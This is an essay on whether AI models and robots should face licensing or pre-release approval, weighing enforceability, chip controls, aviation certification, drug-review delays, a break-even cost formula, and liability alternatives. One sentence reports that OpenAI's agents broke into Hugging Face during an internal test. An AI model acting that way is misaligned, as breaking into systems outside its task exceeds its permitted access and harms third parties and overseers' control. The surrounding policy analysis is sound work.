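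Robots are much more like drones and home-built guns. Their motors, cameras, batteries and computers have many other uses, and hobbyists can combine them. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a design for Berkeley Humanoid Lite, a small humanoid with 3D-printed parts that costs less than $5,000 to build. Vermeer and colleagues at RAND accept that malicious builders would ignore a ban on dangerous combinations of features, and the older cases suggest they are right.

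Evasion matters less for the danger of most concern, a hostile takeover of millions of robots at once. A fleet that size has to come from a large manufacturer with a known address and a product it wants to sell openly, so the regulator can inspect its update system. A rule on robots could therefore prevent a mass hijacking even if it failed to stop a lone attacker.

Published weights fail almost every test. In the smuggling formula, P is close to zero because copies cost nothing, so the fine is the only deterrent. Regulators have to identify the offender before they can impose it.

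Chip controls can still limit what someone does with a stolen model, though they limit a small group only slightly. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold the model, at a cost of about $390,000 in 2024 prices. A criminal gang could afford to buy the chips, or could rent them. Running thousands of copies at once, for a large cyberattack or a commercial service, would take thousands of chips, which is easier to notice.

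### Whether anyone could enforce AI licensing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that the knowledge needed to build powerful models is widespread, the cost of building them keeps falling, and capable models are already available to download. A licence would therefore bind responsible companies, while criminals and hostile governments would ignore it. To catch every unlicensed developer, authorities would need intrusive surveillance of computing worldwide.

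*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that trying to stop the spread of AI could make society more fragile. If only a few licensed companies supplied models, many services would depend on the same systems and share their faults. The paper favours strengthening defences where attacks arrive, for instance with better email filters against AI-written fraud, because these work regardless of who built the model.

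A licence can't permanently keep a capability out of other people's hands. Chip smuggling, for example, grew into a business worth billions within about two years of the first controls. But this objection is strongest against a licence meant to stop criminals. Many of the dangers in question come from large, law-abiding developers, which a licensing authority can easily find. OpenAI's agents, for instance, broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests.

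Supporters of restrictions also value delay. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that developers with the most computing power will usually discover a dangerous capability first. Others reach it later, as algorithms improve and costs fall, so governments have some time to prepare. In 2025, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called this interval an "adaptation buffer". She agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the spread of AI can't be stopped, but wants governments to use the interval to build defences.

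The delay depends on how much computing power the restriction removes. If the computing power needed for a given performance falls to a third of its previous level each year, a developer with a tenth of a rival's computing power is about 2.1 years behind. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's supply, as Epoch estimates, removing all of them would set Chinese developers back by only about four and a half months. A company that relied heavily on smuggled chips would be set back further, and the national delay would be shorter if Chinese factories produced more chips to replace them.

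A few months might be enough to repair software flaws that a new model had learned to exploit, but not to build factories for vaccines. The people responsible for the defences also need to know what to prepare for. They could learn this from mandatory tests of the leading models, even if every unlicensed developer escaped testing, as long as the regulator promptly told them the results.

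## Judging whether the safety gained is worth the cost

Even when everybody obeys it, approval regulation requires expensive tests and delays useful products. Its supporters point to aviation, where regulators approve every airliner design and passengers very rarely die in accidents, though certification is only one possible reason for that record.

### Aviation's record

Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, roughly halving every decade (MIT News, *Study*). IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–25, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–16.

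In 2025, IATA recorded 51 accidents, eight of them fatal. They killed 394 people on board, about twice the five-year average, and two crashes caused more than three-quarters of those deaths. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, counts 85 accidents but only four fatal ones. The counts differ partly because ICAO includes only scheduled flights and IATA leaves out accidents with little damage. As of early December 2026, there had been no comparable airliner disaster that year. But a regional jet hit a fire engine at New York's LaGuardia Airport in March, killing both pilots, and a cargo plane overran a runway in Miami in September, killing five people.

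### How much certification contributes

Most of the deadliest air accidents of 2025 had little obvious connection with faulty design. Calder's *How safe was air travel in 2025?* describes the main ones. An Air India Boeing 787 crashed after its fuel switches moved to "cutoff" shortly after take-off, and the preliminary report did not explain why they moved. An American regional jet collided with an army helicopter near Washington. In Russia, a turboprop flew into the ground in poor weather while its crew used an outdated radio beacon to find the runway.

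The clearest mechanical failure was on an MD-11 cargo plane in Kentucky, which lost an engine during take-off and crashed, killing at least 14 people. American investigators found fatigue cracks in the structure that held the engine to the wing. Boeing told operators in 2011 about earlier failures of a part in that structure, but did not consider them dangerous. In this case, supervision after approval failed more than the original certification did.

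Comparing countries is also informative, because airlines around the world fly the same types of aircraft. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by safety record, and passengers in the worst group were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the best. In 2025, airlines on IATA's safety audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights, while others had 2.55. The audit does not necessarily cause this difference, because well-run airlines may be more willing to undergo it.

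The worst group's figure also includes both 737 MAX crashes, because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian, although the faulty software was American. Even so, a gap this large suggests that airlines, airports and national oversight matter a great deal. Certification may give them all a reliable aircraft to start with, but a comparison between users of the same certified aircraft can't measure that benefit.

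Better technology has helped too. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) gives a ten-year average of about 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights for the newest generation of jets, whose computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits. The rate for the previous generation is about three times as high. Airbus sells the newer jets, and its figures exclude the Air India crash until investigators determine the cause. Regulators approved both generations, so a type certificate alone does not explain the improvement.

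Some of the gains came from rules about equipment and operations. After the TWA crash near Washington in 1974, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of regulators, airlines and manufacturers, reported that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. During that time its members adopted, mostly by voluntary agreement, measures against the most common causes of past crashes.

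Barnett credits a mixture of technology, training and the work of the FAA and the NTSB. His paper measures the trend but does not estimate how much each contributed, and nobody seems to have done so convincingly.

### Home-built aircraft

Home-built aircraft are the nearest thing to a comparison group. Americans may build their own aeroplane and fly it without a type certificate. An inspector examines it and issues an experimental certificate, and the builder then normally has to test-fly it for 25 to 40 hours away from crowded areas.

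*The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (NTSB, 2012) found that home-built aircraft made up nearly 10% of the American general aviation fleet, which consists mainly of private and business aircraft, but had about 15% of its accidents and 21% of its fatal accidents in 2011. Fatal accidents per aircraft were therefore about 2.4 times as common as in the rest of the fleet: (21 ÷ 10) ÷ (79 ÷ 90). The gap per flight hour was wider because home-built aircraft fly less.

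Comparing home-built aircraft with the rest of the fleet exaggerates the difference in safety, because the rest includes business jets with professional crews. But when the NTSB compared home-built aircraft with similar certified aircraft on similar flights, the home-built ones still had more than their share of accidents, especially fatal ones.

General inexperience does not explain this. Pilots who had accidents in home-built aircraft had flown at least as many hours in total as those who had accidents in certified ones, but significantly fewer in the type they were flying. Many of the home-built accidents happened during the aircraft's first flights or soon after someone bought it second-hand. A pilot can learn to fly in a Cessna model that thousands of others have flown, but the first pilot of a home-built aircraft has to find out how it handles. People who choose to fly an aircraft they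 built themselves may also accept more risk.

The main causes were engine failure and loss of control in flight. Certification probably helps with both, since it covers fuel systems and behaviour near a stall, but practice flying the same type of aircraft probably would too. Structural failures were uncommon, even though nobody had certified the structures. The NTSB recommended fuel-system tests, better plans for test flights and more training for new owners, but did not ask the FAA to require type certificates.

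If certification accounted for the whole difference, it would cut fatal accidents per aircraft by a little more than half. That is a substantial benefit, but much smaller than the gap between private and airline flying. Certified small aircraft in the United States have a fatal accident about once every 100,000 hours, and the rate for American airlines is less than a hundredth of that. In the EU, non-commercial flying caused 109 of the 116 deaths in air accidents in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU aviation deaths soar to 116 in 2025, mostly private flights* (2026). Stricter design standards for airliners explain part of the gap, but airline flights also have two professional pilots, supervised maintenance and constant help from air traffic control.

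A robot regulator that copied only the type certificate would thus be copying a fairly small part of what makes flying safe.

### The price of a certificate

Boeing launched the 777X, a new version of a 1990s airliner, in 2013 and planned to deliver the first one in 2020. In October 2025 it postponed the delivery to 2027 and took a $4.9 billion charge. The FAA had become more cautious after the 737 MAX crashes, but Boeing also had trouble with the engines and found cracks in the parts that attach them, so certification caused only some of the delay. The cost of certification is hard to isolate for any airliner, because a manufacturer would do much of the testing anyway.

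The problem is clearer with small aircraft. Congress found in 2013 that the average small aeroplane in the United States was 40 years old, and blamed regulatory barriers for the lack of investment in new designs. The Cessna 172, which is still in production, received its type certificate in 1955. Congress told the FAA to simplify its standards for small aeroplanes, known as Part 23, and since 2017 they have more often specified the result a design must achieve than the method for achieving it.

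An expensive approval process can make flying more dangerous by keeping safety equipment out of aircraft. Instruments that show how close a wing is to stalling help prevent loss of control, but for years few small aircraft had them. The approval process was meant to ensure that the instruments worked, but its cost and complexity limited their use, so the FAA simplified it in 2014.

The cost of certification per machine depends on how many are sold. If getting a design approved costs $50 million, that adds $50,000 to the price of each aircraft in a run of 1,000 and $250,000 to each specialised robot in a run of 200, but only $50 to each of a million household robots. Cost is therefore a weak argument against certifying mass-market robots, which could also cause harm on the largest scale.

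### What delay has cost in medicine and on the roads

Economists have studied the losses from delay mostly in medicine. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman examined the 1962 law that made American drug companies prove that their products worked. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. He compared the net loss to a tax of 5% to 10% on prescription drugs.

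Some of that decline would have happened anyway. In a 1978 study, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. That leaves roughly a twofold fall attributable to the American rules, which is still a large effect.

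Peltzman's critics also point to the harms that review prevents, which are harder to count. The best-known example is thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe when its American distributor applied for FDA approval in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better safety data. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide but fewer than 20 in the United States, where doctors had received it for trials. Kelsey used powers dating from 1938, so the case supports safety review but not the requirement to prove effectiveness, which Peltzman criticised.

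The fees that Congress introduced in 1992 paid for more reviewers and came with deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000 years, even if faster review caused all of that harm. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Both findings could be true if extra reviewers made the system better and rushed decisions made it worse.

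Delaying a new product leads to more deaths when it would replace a more dangerous one. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) modelled many possible futures for self-driving cars. In most of them, allowing the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives over time than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The result depends on the cars improving with use, and on the public tolerating the deaths they cause in the meantime. It would apply to a robot that prevents falls among the elderly, but much less to one that folds laundry, because that robot would save few lives.

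### A break-even calculation

A review is worthwhile if

Δp × H > C

where Δp is the reduction in the probability of a harm, H is the size of that harm, and C is the benefit lost to delay plus the cost of the review itself.

Suppose a review delays the release of a new AI model by 30 days, at a total cost of $1 billion. The delay would cost about that much if 100 million people each got $10 a month more value from the new model than from the one they already had. The table shows how much the review must reduce the probability of a disaster to break even.

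| Size of harm | Reduction in probability needed |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100 percentage points |
| $10 billion | 10 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 1 percentage point |
| $1 trillion | 0.1 percentage points |
| $10 trillion | 0.01 percentage points |

A single $1 billion harm can never justify this review, which would only break even if it were sure to prevent a harm that was otherwise certain. Some laws set their thresholds near this level. SB 53, for example, defines catastrophic risk as starting at $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. The US Transportation Department values a life at about $13 million when it assesses safety rules, so 50 deaths count as about $650 million. A month's delay would not be worthwhile to prevent one event that barely reaches either threshold, but it might be for a model that could cause many such events.

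The expected value of reviewing a model that could cause $1 trillion in harm is that amount multiplied by three probabilities: the chance that the model would cause the disaster without a review, the chance that reviewers would notice the danger, and the chance that they could then prevent the harm. If these are 1%, 50% and 40%, the review reduces the risk by 0.2 percentage points and is worth $2 billion, twice its $1 billion cost. If the first probability is only 0.1%, the review is worth $200 million, which is less than it costs.

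The last figure is below 100% because a rival may release a similar model or somebody may steal the original. Nobody has measured any of the three figures for a frontier model, so two people can agree on the arithmetic and still reach opposite conclusions about licensing. Much of the public argument about licensing is a disagreement over the first figure.

Very large harms make the formula unreliable. If a disaster would cost $100 trillion, a little less than a year of the world's economic output, the review needs to reduce its probability by only 0.001 percentage points to justify its cost. No one can estimate a change that small, so the formula could be used to defend almost any delay. A sensible regulator would want specific evidence, such as a worrying test result, before holding a model for months to prevent such a disaster.

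The same reasoning suggests that strictness should vary with the stakes. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat applied it to drug trials in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). The usual standard accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. They calculated that about 25% would be better for pancreatic cancer, where patients have little to lose, and a little over 1% for prostate cancer.

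### Why a month matters more for AI than for aircraft

The comparison with aviation is weakest on timing, because a process that an aircraft manufacturer could easily accommodate might last for most of an AI model's useful life. Manufacturers can sell an airliner design for 50 years, so five years of certification equals a tenth of that time. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's newest public model for less than three months before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, so a 30-day review would have taken more than a third of that period.

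Delays can also accumulate. If a developer had to get approval for each model before starting the next, and each review added 30 days, the tenth model would arrive 300 days late. Regulators can avoid much of this delay by reviewing a model while the developer is still training it, as *Certified Safe* proposes.

On the other hand, refusing to approve a product does less harm when it would soon have been replaced anyway. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers waited less than two months for a replacement, whereas airlines that ordered the 777X will have waited seven extra years if Boeing meets its new date. The danger may also last much longer than the product, because someone who has stolen a model's weights can still use them after the developer has moved on to a better model.

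### Liability, disclosure and stronger defences

A review also has to be better than other uses of the same money. One alternative is to let victims sue, which Steven Shavell compared with regulation in his classic paper *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Lawsuits work well when a company understands the risks better than officials do, because it can then choose the cheapest precautions. Regulation works better when the company could not pay for the harm or would probably not be sued.

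All of this applies to frontier AI. Developers know their models best, but hardly any company could pay $1 trillion in damages, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes a partial solution. Courts would award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so a developer would pay for the danger while it was still solvent. This works only if such an accident happens before a catastrophe does.

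Lawsuits also have drawbacks, as small aircraft again show. Cessna stopped making single-engine piston aircraft in 1986 and blamed the expense of liability. It resumed production after Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that aircraft had fewer accidents once they passed that age. A likely reason is that pilots and owners took more care when they or their families could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. This is an argument against relying on liability where users control the risk, but it does not apply to bystanders.

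Disclosure is cheaper, but a standard example of its benefits has been challenged. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by about 20%. A 2019 reanalysis by Daniel Ho and colleagues found that a regional salmonella outbreak before the change explained the apparent improvement. Even if the grades had worked, the result might not carry over to AI, because diners can choose another restaurant, but the people most exposed to a dangerous AI model may not be its customers.

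The third alternative is to strengthen defences, for example by repairing software faster or checking orders for synthetic DNA. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that these defences also work against unlicensed and foreign models. They can also reduce the value of requiring approval. Suppose that a $1 billion approval review would reduce the risk of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.3 percentage points on its own, while defences costing $200 million would reduce it by 0.25 points. If the defences were already in place, the review would reduce the risk by only another 0.05 points. The review alone would prevent $3 billion in expected losses, but after the defences it would prevent only $500 million, which is less than it costs.

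Supporters of approval reply that the defences may not be ready, and that officials need test results to know what to defend against. They add that liability and disclosure leave the decision to release with the developer. Boeing lost roughly $20 billion over the 737 MAX, yet the prospect of such losses did not make it fix MCAS in time to prevent the crashes. This is a fair point about liability, but certification did not prevent them either.

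Road death rates in the US and the EU are very weak evidence for requiring approval before sale. American car manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and the government relies on sample tests, recalls and lawsuits. In the EU, an authority must approve a car model before anyone sells it. Americans are more than twice as likely as Europeans to die on the road, but they also drive farther, and speed limits, seat-belt use and drink-driving differ between the two places.

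Governments can combine these methods, but approval sometimes weakens liability. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the FDA's approval of certain high-risk medical devices bars most state-law claims that they were unsafe. A year later it allowed a patient to sue over the warnings on an approved drug. If an AI licence barred similar claims, developers might take fewer precautions beyond those the regulator demanded. The law should therefore state that approval does not protect developers from lawsuits, at least until regulators have shown that they can recognise a dangerous model.
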